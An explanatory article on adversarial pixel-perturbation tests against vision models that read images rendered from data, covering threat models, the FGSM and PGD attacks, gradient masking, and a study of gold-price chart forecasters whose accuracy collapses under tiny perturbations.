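# Pixel perturbation tests on images rendered from data: threat models and the robustness claims they support

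## What are image-rendered inputs, and what does a threat model specify?

An image-rendered input is a picture that software draws from other data so that a computer-vision model can process it. The data may be a table of prices, the bytes of a program, a sentence or the code of a web page. To test how easily such a model goes wrong, researchers usually use a method from photograph recognition and search for the small pixel change that most harms the model's answer. But someone who trades gold or writes a computer virus normally affects the pixels only indirectly, by setting a price or writing code that software then turns into an image. What the pixel test measures in such a case depends on how the image is produced and what the tester assumes about the attacker.

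### From data to decision

A fixed program, the *renderer* R, turns *source data* z into an image x = R(z). A model f takes the image and gives an output f(x), such as the probability that a price will rise tomorrow. A person or another program then uses that output to decide, for example, whether to buy, quarantine a file or click a button.

$$z \;\longrightarrow\; x = R(z) \;\longrightarrow\; f(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{decision}$$

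The letters z and x follow *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on malware classifiers. Pierazzi and colleagues call the collection of real objects, such as programs, the problem space, and they call the function that turns an object into numbers the feature mapping. A renderer is a feature mapping whose numbers form a picture. The distinction between z and x matters because R only maps z to x. For software, as Pierazzi and colleagues note, the mapping typically has no inverse, so an attacker who knows which x would fool the model still does not know which z to write.

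Six kinds of rendered image come up most often:

- A price chart shows each day's trading as a vertical bar, often with the day's volume underneath.
- A Gramian angular field turns a series of n numbers into an n × n picture: it rescales each number to lie between −1 and 1, treats it as the cosine of an angle, and sets the pixel in row i and column j to the cosine of the sum of angles i and j.
- A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency in a sound recording is at each moment.
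- A byte plot takes each byte of a program file, a number from 0 to 255, as the grey level of one pixel.
- Rendered text is type on a blank canvas, which a language model processes as a row of small squares.
- A screenshot is the picture that a browser or an operating system draws from page code and the state of the running programs.

A renderer can both lose and add information. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (Lokhande, Di Troia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical byte plot, which fills a grid of 224 × 224 pixels row by row with the first 50,176 bytes of the file and pads shorter files with zeros. Changing byte 60,000 therefore alters the program but not the image. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) notes that the row breaks in a byte plot add separations that do not exist in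 the file.

### Why anyone draws the data at all

One motive for rendering data as images is to reuse vision models. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, explains that presenting market data as charts gives researchers access to mature network designs and training methods. It is less clear how much of a model trained on photographs carries over. Lokhande and colleagues passed malware images through three networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained simple classifiers on the outputs without changing the networks. The best result was 73.8% accuracy over 17 malware families, compared with 74.8% for a small network trained on the malware images themselves and 77.8% for handcrafted measures of shape and texture. *ThreatVisionAI* (2026) keeps the design of ResNet-18, a standard photograph network, but discards its trained weights on the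 ground that they do not transfer cleanly to byte patterns. For byte images, the network's design therefore seems more useful than what it learned from photographs.

Text is rendered for a different reason. An ordinary language model splits its input into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and performs worse on scripts that the list covers badly. PIXEL, the model in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), has no vocabulary. Its renderer draws text on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 wide, divided into 529 squares, and can handle any script that a font covers. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a model that also generates text and trained it on eight languages. On a classification benchmark in 14 languages absent from its training, the model averaged up to 29.9, against 26.2 for a vocabulary-based model trained on the same text.

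Rendering text as an image can also reduce the number of tokens, the units in which a language model handles its input. The model in *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) recovered text with 97% precision when the text would have filled fewer than ten times as many tokens as its image. At twenty times as many, precision fell to about 60%.

Screenshots are the easiest image-rendered input to justify, because an AI agent that works from the screen can use any program made for people without a special interface.

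### Gold prices as two pictures

Ma's study, for example, uses daily records of spot gold on the Shanghai Gold Exchange from September 2005 to August 2025. Each record contains the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the trading volume. For each sample, a program draws the last 15 trading days as two grey images of 256 × 256 pixels, and a model predicts whether the next day's closing price will be higher.

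The first image is a price and volume chart on a black background. In the upper three quarters, a vertical line runs from each day's lowest price to its highest, small ticks mark the open and the close, and grey shading fills the range between them. The lower quarter shows volume bars. The renderer divides each day's volume by the 95th percentile of a trailing window and caps the result at 1, so that one day of very high volume does not shrink the other bars.

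The second image is a grid of technical indicators, which are values that traders compute from prices and volumes, such as moving averages and measures of momentum. Fifteen indicators over 15 days make a table of 225 entries. The renderer rescales each row so that its lowest value in the window becomes black and its highest white. It then enlarges the table to full size, which turns each entry into a uniform block about 17 pixels on a side. Some models get one of the two images and some get both.

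Fifteen days with five figures each make 75 numbers. The indicators also use prices from before the window. A 15-day average for the first day, for example, includes the 14 days before it. The two images together have 131,072 pixels.

### What a threat model specifies

A *threat model* specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and which changes are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides threat models into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). For rendered images, it helps to split capabilities into which part of the pipeline the attacker can alter and how much they may change there.

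A claim of robustness means little without a stated threat model. A large enough change will break any model, so the claim is either trivially false or, if whoever makes the claim can rule out each counterexample afterwards, impossible to refute. Carlini and colleagues make this argument for defences in general, including those unrelated to security.

A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack on a classifier C succeeds if the altered input x′ gets any wrong answer, C(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if x′ gets a particular answer, C(x′) = y\*. The two goals are the same for the gold forecast, because "up" and "down" are the only answers. A malware author has a narrower goal, since they need a malicious file to pass as harmless and gain nothing if a harmless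 file is flagged as malicious.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues still want testers to assume a white-box attacker, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails once the design leaks. The more recent *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts the computation an attack requires.

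A single number can specify which changes to pixels are allowed, but allowed changes to source data are much harder to specify. Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that such changes must meet. The attacker must be able to make the change. The altered object must still function, so altered malware must still run and do harm. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine processing such as image compression or the removal of dead code.

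### Four places where an attacker may stand

Papers omit the attacker's access more often than any other part of the threat model. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers studying adversarial examples commonly assume, without saying so, that the attacker edits the pixels directly. When an image is rendered from data, there are at least four places where the attacker might have access.

An attacker may change the source data. For example, the owner of a fraudulent web page can rewrite its code so that the browser used to check the page renders a different image. Such attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST describes a study in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial image-based phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. Changes to the source data must pass through the renderer R, so the model receives only *reachable images*, those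 that R would produce from source data the attacker can bring about.

The renderer's settings are a second place where the image can be changed. If someone replaces a font on the server that draws the text, every letter changes shape while the text stays the same. This can also happen by accident. Hu and colleagues found that rendering tools which rely on the host machine's fonts silently fall back on system defaults, so the same text can look different on two computers. They wrote a renderer with bundled fonts to prevent this. *When Vision Fails* (2023) concludes that anyone who publishes a model for rendered text must also specify the font, the font size and how the canvas is handled.

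In a byte plot, the sensitive setting is the image width, which may be fixed or may depend on file size, according to *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025). Making the image one pixel wider shifts each row one pixel further out of line with the row above, although no byte has changed. Rendering settings affect performance even without an attacker. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of drawing the same text for PIXEL. The best one draws characters in pairs, and it let a model with 22 million parameters match the original with 86 million.

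Third, the attacker may have access to the stored image file. For example, a customer might retouch a screenshot of a bank transfer before sending it as proof of payment. The renderer has already run, so it no longer limits what the picture can show, but the file format still does. An 8-bit grey image has 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every change is a whole multiple of 1/255.

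The last place an attacker can change the image is the array of numbers inside the program. Software loads the image file and converts it into numbers between 0 and 1 before passing it to the model. An attacker at this point can write any value, including fractions of a grey level. A common example is a tampered update to the library that loads images. NIST lists control over source code, including third-party libraries, as a possible attacker capability. In many systems, an attacker with that much control could also overwrite the model's answer, and would then have little reason to change pixels.

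### Budgets, balls and success rates

A *pixel attack* changes pixel values directly, each independently of the others, and its threat model needs a limit. The *budget* ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The *pixel ball* around an image x with d pixels is the set of all images within that budget:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i \,\}$$

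The word "ball" is a little misleading, since the set is a box. Each pixel can change by up to ε, no matter how much the others change. With ε = 1/255, an attacker can shift all 65,536 pixels of a gold chart at once, making each one grey level lighter or darker (black pixels can only get lighter), and most people would not notice.

Let the loss L be a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y. The *worst-case sensitivity* of the model at x is then the largest loss anywhere in the ball, and Carlini and colleagues give its average over the data as a standard measure of robustness:

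$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Two simpler figures appear more often. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which the model classifies every image in the ball correctly, including the original. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images on which the attack reached its goal. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack on those 900 causes 720 errors. The attack success rate is 80% (720 of 900), and the measured robust accuracy is 18% (180 of 1,000). Papers differ on whether they count images that the model already got wrong, so success rates from two papers may not be comparable.

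Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Testers usually can't compute the maximum over the ball exactly, so they run a search and report the worst image they find, and a better search might break some of the 180. A lower limit requires a *certificate*, which is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the model's answer.

In Ma's threat model for the gold images, the attacker seeks any wrong answer, has white-box knowledge, and changes pixel values directly. The attacker may alter one image or both, within pixel balls with budgets of a quarter, a half, three quarters and one whole grey level. Ma presents the exercise as a stress test of the representation and does not claim that a realistic financial adversary could carry it out. At the smallest budget, several of the models lose what little forecasting skill they had.

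## How is a worst-case pixel test run, and what did one find on price charts?

A pixel test searches the pixel ball for the image that raises the model's loss the most. The ball contains too many images to try them all. Even if each pixel of a gold chart can only stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are up to 3^65,536 images. Testers therefore use the model's gradients to guide the search. The two usual methods are the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one step, and *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many. Ma ran both on the gold images.

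### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. The method treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels, which is roughly true for a small change δ:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;\approx\; L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Here g_i is the gradient at pixel i, or how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets lighter. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the tester can choose each δ_i separately. The best choice is to spend the whole budget everywhere, making a pixel lighter where g_i is positive and darker where it is negative:

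$$x' = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x),y))\big)$$

The tester runs the model on the image, compares the output with the correct answer, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass, and then shifts each pixel by ε. The clip function sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the |g_i|, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

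For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst image in the ball exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In a neural network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, so the worst image may lie in a different direction from the one FGSM takes.

### Many steps: PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard test. If α is the step size and Π returns an image to the nearest point of the pixel ball, each step is

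$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

The full procedure is:

1. Start from a random image in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the ball to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Repeat the whole search from other random starts and keep the worst image.

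Suppose a pixel has grey level 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The pixel may take any value from 92 to 108. If the search starts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection returns to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel's value can go back down. To move across the range and back like this, the search needs steps that add up to more than the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested with 20 steps of 2 levels, a total of 40, and a budget of 8.

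The choice of method can decide the result. Mądry and colleagues trained the same network in three ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Accuracy, no attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Photographs altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
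| Photographs altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A test using only FGSM would have shown the FGSM-trained network to be more accurate under attack than without one. FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that the network had learned to recognise them, but the network had no resistance to a white-box PGD attack.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can give to the model to confirm the failure, however crude the search was. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of settings, found nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas its designer must show that no attack can work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

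Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven appeared strong because their gradients gave the attack no useful direction. New attacks within the defences' stated budgets broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Four fell to 0% accuracy. The two defences without this problem both used training on attacked images, and one was the PGD training of Mądry's group.

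This problem is called *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few grey levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started, even though the ball still contains harmful images. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by including the rounding when they computed the output but leaving it out when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still good enough for PGD to follow.

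*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines whether published defences were adequately evaluated and, where they were not, explains how to build a stronger attack for each one. A weak evaluation does not make the underlying technique worthless, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

### Checks on the strength of an attack

Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have exposed past mistakes. The simplest is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run used too few. They report that white-box attacks on photographs with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases have needed a million. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so testers have little reason to limit themselves to fewer.

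Carlini and colleagues suggest starting the search from at least ten random points, in case some runs get stuck. In a test on handwritten digits by Mądry and colleagues, a hardened network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests that PGD rarely falls far short of the worst case, though it can't rule out a few isolated images that are far worse.

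Testers should also raise the budget until the model fails completely. The attack's success rate should grow with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At a budget of ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attack.

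Some patterns in the results suggest that masked gradients are misleading the search. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, which have strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling in the ball finds failures where the gradient search finds none.
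- A larger budget does not increase success.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that it is also suspicious when PGD does far better than a reasonable one-step attack, because this means the gradient at the original image does not point in a useful direction. The FGSM-trained network above is an extreme case, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

Running at least one attack that uses no gradients also helps. Some of these attacks estimate the gradient from many queries, and others move along the boundary where the model's answer changes. They should do worse than PGD on nearly every image, and any image where they do better is worth examining. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item on it.

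### Reasons to test the worst case

The same guidance gives three reasons for running these tests. The first is that a real attacker may exist. The second is to assess reliability under unforeseeable conditions. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but a deliberate search may find it directly. If a strong search finds no fault, one is unlikely to turn up by chance. The third is to compare machines with people, because changes that reduce a network to guessing often don't affect a person's answer.

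Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel balls match real threats poorly. They value the balls' exact definition, and they think a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threat models. That inference needs separate evidence for rendered images.

### The gold study

In Ma's study, the next day's return is r = (c_{t+1} − c_t)/c_t, where c_t is the closing price on day t, and the correct forecast is "up" when r is positive. On many days the price hardly moves, which makes the label close to noise, so Ma drops every sample where |r| is below a threshold. The main experiments use a threshold of 0.6%, which keeps 1,989 of 4,839 samples. A trader could not apply this filter because it depends on the next day's price, and Ma presents it only as a way to define an offline benchmark.

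Ma split the remaining samples by date, using the earliest 1,380 for training, the next 240 for choosing which version of the model to keep, and the latest 279 for testing. At least 20 trading days separate the groups, so that overlapping 15-day windows don't leak information between them. Ma trained each model eight times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

The two network designs are Lite-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, and a ResNet-18 that starts from weights learned on ImageNet. Each design comes in versions that take only the price chart, only the indicator image, or both. In *early fusion*, the two images enter one network as separate channels of a single image, like the colour channels of a photograph. In *late fusion*, each image has its own network, and a final layer combines their outputs. Training for some late-fusion models also penalises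 disagreement between the two networks.

The score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how well the forecasts track the true directions:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{F_{\text{up}}\,F_{\text{down}}\,A_{\text{up}}\,A_{\text{down}}}}$$

TP and TN count the correct "up" and "down" forecasts, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. F_up and F_down, under the root, count all "up" and "down" forecasts, and A_up and A_down count the actual rises and falls. A perfect forecaster scores 1, a guesser scores about 0, and a forecaster who is always wrong scores −1. When "up" and "down" are equally common in both the forecasts and the outcomes, the MCC is twice the share of correct forecasts minus 1, so a score of 0.082 means about 54% of forecasts are correct.

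Without the filter, the neural networks averaged −0.002, so they had learned nothing usable. With the filter at 0.6%, the average was 0.082, and at 0.8% it was 0.092. At 1%, where only 124 test samples remained, it fell to 0.030.

### What the attacks did

The table gives the MCC before and after PGD attacks at the 0.6% threshold. Its late-fusion models are those with the strongest disagreement penalty.

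| Model | Images it takes | Image attacked | No attack | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite-CNN | price chart | price chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Lite-CNN | indicators | indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| Lite-CNN, early fusion | both | price chart | 0.089 | 0.030 | −0.104 |
| Lite-CNN, early fusion | both | indicators | 0.089 | 0.033 | −0.094 |
| Lite-CNN, early fusion | both | both | 0.089 | −0.014 | −0.317 |
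| Lite-CNN, late fusion | both | price chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Lite-CNN, late fusion | both | indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Lite-CNN, late fusion | both | both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18 | price chart | price chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet-18 | indicators | indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | both | price chart | 0.095 | −0.211 | −0.774 |
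| ResNet-18, late fusion | both | indicators | 0.095 | −0.959 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | both | both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

On the indicator image, a pixel change of a quarter of one grey level lowers ResNet-18's score from 0.082 to −0.999, or roughly one correct forecast among 2,232 (279 days in each of eight runs). The same attack on the same pictures reduces Lite-CNN's correct forecasts by about 8 out of 279. The fragility therefore depends at least partly on which network processes the picture.

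Late fusion helps in some cases. When PGD changes only the indicator image by up to a full grey level, the late-fusion Lite-CNN falls from 0.121 to 0.084, a loss of about five forecasts, while the early-fusion version falls to −0.094. For ResNet-18, late fusion reduces the effect of attacks on the price chart but barely helps against attacks on the indicators. When both images are attacked at once at a full grey level, every two-image model in the table falls below zero.

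Ma repeated the tests at the 0.8% threshold on 181 test samples and found the same broad pattern. ResNet-18 on the indicator image fell from 0.108 to −1.000 at a quarter of a grey level. An early-fusion ResNet-18 fell from 0.043 to −0.830 under an attack on the indicators alone. The late-fusion Lite-CNN fell from 0.103 to 0.064 at a full grey level.

Ma attributes the late-fusion result to redundancy, arguing that when an attack corrupts one image, the half of the model that handles the other still supplies usable evidence. That may be right, but the late-fusion Lite-CNN could also depend very little on the indicators. An attack on its price chart lowers its score by 0.150, compared with 0.197 for the model that has only the chart. If redundancy were the main reason, one would expect a smaller drop.

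Ma also scored the two halves separately, and both scores were near zero. This doesn't settle the question because the training loss compared the separate outputs only with each other, so nothing trained them to predict the true direction. A more direct test would swap the indicator images between days and measure how much skill the model loses.

### Little skill to lose

With 279 test samples, the MCC of random guessing varies by about 1/√279 = 0.06 from one test set to another. The ResNet-18 score of 0.082 is less than one and a half times that, and the best score in the table, 0.121, is about twice. Averaging over eight seeds helps only partly, because all eight runs use the same 279 days, and averaging doesn't remove chance effects specific to those days. Ma also chose the 0.6% threshold after comparing unattacked scores at six thresholds, which makes it more likely that the chosen threshold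 scored well by chance. The difference between 0.089 for early fusion and 0.121 for late fusion before any attack is too small to show that either is better.

The large drops are statistically clear, but they mostly measure how easily the models' forecasts change, not how much skill is lost. PGD pushes every forecast away from the truth by raising the loss against the true direction of the next day's price, which nobody knows when the forecast is due. A model with no skill would still be right on about half the days, and its score would also fall to −1 if PGD could reverse all of those correct forecasts. Of ResNet-18's total drop of 1.081 on the indicators, only 0.082 is skill that the model had to begin with.

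About 54% of the forecasts were right, and the attack reversed nearly all of them. It pushed the wrong forecasts further in the wrong direction, so the test does not show whether those could be reversed too. Someone who wanted the model to predict "up" every day would need a targeted attack, which does not require knowing tomorrow's price.

### A quarter of a grey level

Ma stores the images in 8 bits, so each pixel starts at a whole grey level. If the attack moves a pixel from level 100 to 100.25, saving the image rounds the pixel back to 100. The saved image is then identical to the original, so the changes at the smallest budget can exist only in the array of numbers inside the program.

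With a budget of half a level, a change of exactly that size is a tie, which may round either way. With a budget of three quarters, a change of that size rounds to a full level, so the saved image exceeds the budget. These results assume rounding to the nearest level. Some software drops the fraction instead, which would turn 99.75 into 99.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that rounding pixels to whole grey levels rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 levels, but can't be ignored for much smaller changes. It measures all its success rates after rounding. When rounding makes an attack fail, a further search that changes one pixel at a time by whole levels can restore it. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) compared the success rates of 20 attack tools before and after conversion to whole levels. Most were affected, and ten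 had no way to avoid or reduce the loss. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down.

With a budget of one full grey level (ε = 1/255), the gold tests use images closer to those a file can store. FGSM always produces whole grey levels at this budget, but PGD can leave a pixel between two levels, and Ma's procedure has no rounding step. ResNet-18 already fails almost completely at a quarter of that budget, so it would probably still fail if the images were rounded. Lite-CNN's smaller drops are less certain to remain after rounding.

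The quarter-level result is still evidence about the model. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input, yet such differences reverse ResNet-18's prediction.

### How strong was the search?

Ma's PGD starts from the original image and takes ten steps of ε/10. The steps add up to the budget, so a pixel changes by the full ε only if all ten go in the same direction. If one step goes the opposite way, the pixel ends 0.8ε from its original value. The PGD tests on CIFAR-10 described above used a random start, and their steps added up to five times the budget.

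A better search could only find more failures, so this weakness leaves the findings of fragility intact, but a better search might lower the late-fusion Lite-CNN's score of 0.084 under the indicator-only attack. Ma partly checked this by running PGD from several random starts on the late-fusion Lite-CNN models at a budget of 2/255, and the results did not get materially worse. Ma takes this as a sign that the loss is nearly linear over such small perturbations, so the starting point hardly matters. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that FGSM often does nearly as well as PGD at small budgets.

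The scores also fall as the budget grows, as expected. For the same model and attack, they go from 0.121 to 0.113, 0.084 and then 0.048 at two grey levels. This suggests that 0.084 is probably close to the true worst case. But it is still an upper limit, and both of Ma's attacks use gradients, so the most useful addition would be an attack that doesn't.

Ma calls the exercise a "representation-level stress test" of one way of drawing the data and combining the images. Applying the single-image attacks to a market takes particular care, because both images come from the same price records and the test does not show whether a trader could corrupt one without changing the other.

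## What does such a test establish about a model's representation?

If a change within the pixel ball reverses a forecast, the model's output depends on something in the pixels that changed. The test does not identify what that is, but it can be partly inferred from the calculations used to find the change.

### Many small dependences added up

Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, changing each pixel by at most ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the |g_i|, where g_i is the gradient at pixel i. Suppose an image has 65,536 pixels, as a gold chart does, and every gradient has the same size m, some positive and some negative. If ε is one level, or 1/255, each pixel contributes at most m/255, and the largest total rise is 65,536m/255, or about 257m. If each pixel instead gets one level lighter or darker at random, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes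 by √65,536 × m/255, or about m. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but choosing the signs to raise the loss makes the effect 256 times as large.

This calculation assumes that every pixel can get either lighter or darker. Much of a price chart is black, and black pixels can't get darker, so the worst case for such a chart would be closer to half of 257m.

The pixel test therefore measures the sum of many tiny dependences and doesn't show how they are distributed. A model that depends on only 256 pixels, each with a gradient of 256m, has the same worst case of 257m. Random noise would distinguish the two models, because its typical effect on the second is about 16m.

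Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived the same result for other ways of limiting the change. To check how well it describes real networks, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods for keeping gradients small. A network's average gradient size predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever method they used. Their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels. The gold tests mostly use smaller budgets, so the approximation is a reasonable starting point for them too.

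A higher loss does not always change the answer. Let s(x) be the model's score for "up" minus its score for "down". To first order, an attack can reverse the forecast when

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right| \;>\; |s(x)|$$

A model can fail this test because its gradients are large or because its two scores are nearly tied. Near ties would be unsurprising in a model of next-day gold prices, which are close to unpredictable. Researchers who want to know why one network fails sooner than another should report both the size of the gradients and the gap between the scores.

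### The part that source data can exploit

The gradient g covers every pixel, but a trader or a data error changes prices. If the renderer R is smooth, a small change dz in the source data changes the image by J dz. Here J is the *Jacobian* of R, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each source number. The change in the loss is then

$$g^{\top}(J\,dz) \;=\; (J^{\top}g)^{\top}dz$$

The vector Jᵀg has one entry per source number. Each entry adds up the pixel gradients, weighted by how strongly that number moves each pixel. Small changes to the source data can exploit nothing else in g. One can therefore split the gradient into two parts at right angles:

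$$g = g_{\text{data}} + g_{\text{rest}}, \qquad J^{\top}g_{\text{rest}} = 0$$

The first part lies along image changes that small data changes can produce. A pixel attack exploits both.

The 15-day price chart shows 75 numbers if we hold the scale of the volume bars fixed. Small data changes can therefore move the image in at most 75 of its 65,536 dimensions. If g pointed in a random direction, g_data would have only about 3% of g's length. A trained model's gradient is not random, so we would hope for a larger share, but g_rest could still be large.

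Each of the indicator image's 225 entries fills a uniform block of about 291 pixels, so changing the data can only lighten or darken a whole block, while a pixel attack can lighten some pixels in the block and darken others. If the signs of the gradients within each block were random, shifting every block by one grey level in the direction that raises the loss would raise it by about 12m, compared with 257m for the pixel attack. The 12m figure overestimates what changes to the data could do, because the 225 entries come from the same prices and can't all move independently.

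The split suits a Gramian angular field, which is smooth enough, but not a price chart, which has hard edges. As a closing price rises, its tick stays in place and then jumps a whole row, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In a byte plot, each byte sets its own pixel, so g_rest is zero wherever the image shows real bytes. A malware author is limited instead by the need to keep the program running.

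The split also applies to only one image at a time. A large price move can change a chart in a direction perpendicular to every small move, so g_rest need not be meaningless everywhere unless the possible images form a flat surface.

### Why training leaves the rest unconstrained

Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. In a simple network, each training step adds a combination of the training images to a neuron's weights, so the weight on that pixel keeps its random starting value. If the pixel is grey in a new image, the output changes by an amount that training never corrected. The same is true of any direction in pixel space along which no training image has a component.

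Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this argument into a proof. Let a be the share of neurons that are active for an input, and b the share of all directions that lie at right angles to the data. With high probability over the starting weights, the gradient of the output in those unused directions has a length of at least

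$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,b}{2}}$$

With half the neurons active and nearly all directions unused, this is about 0.5. If that gradient stayed constant, a change of length 2 would cancel an output of 1. An image of 65,536 pixels with values around 1 has a length of 256, so the change would be less than 1% of the image's length. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that such a change exists, which a large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee. They also show that a single direction works for every input and only the size of the change depends on the image. The second proof needs more unused directions than neurons.

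Melamed and colleagues reduced handwritten digits to 32 dimensions and trained networks with different starting weights. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made attacks outside the data's dimensions harder but had almost no effect on attacks within them. In their theory, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step, also reduces the gradient outside the data's dimensions. A training setting can therefore improve a pixel-test score considerably while barely changing how the model responds to data.

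The gold networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The proof covers networks with two fully connected layers, where only the first is trained, and data that fill a flat subspace. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image, so pixels that are always black share weights with pixels that vary. ResNet-18 also starts from weights pretrained on photographs. The mechanism may still operate in these networks, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

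In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) describe the same problem for curved data. They treat the possible images of a class as a surface, or *manifold*, inside the space of all images. Its *codimension* is the number of pixels minus the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and each extra codimension gives an attacker another direction in which to leave the surface. They tested this with two classes of points on concentric circles of radius 1 and 3. Networks became steadily easier to fool as the same circles were placed in spaces with more dimensions.

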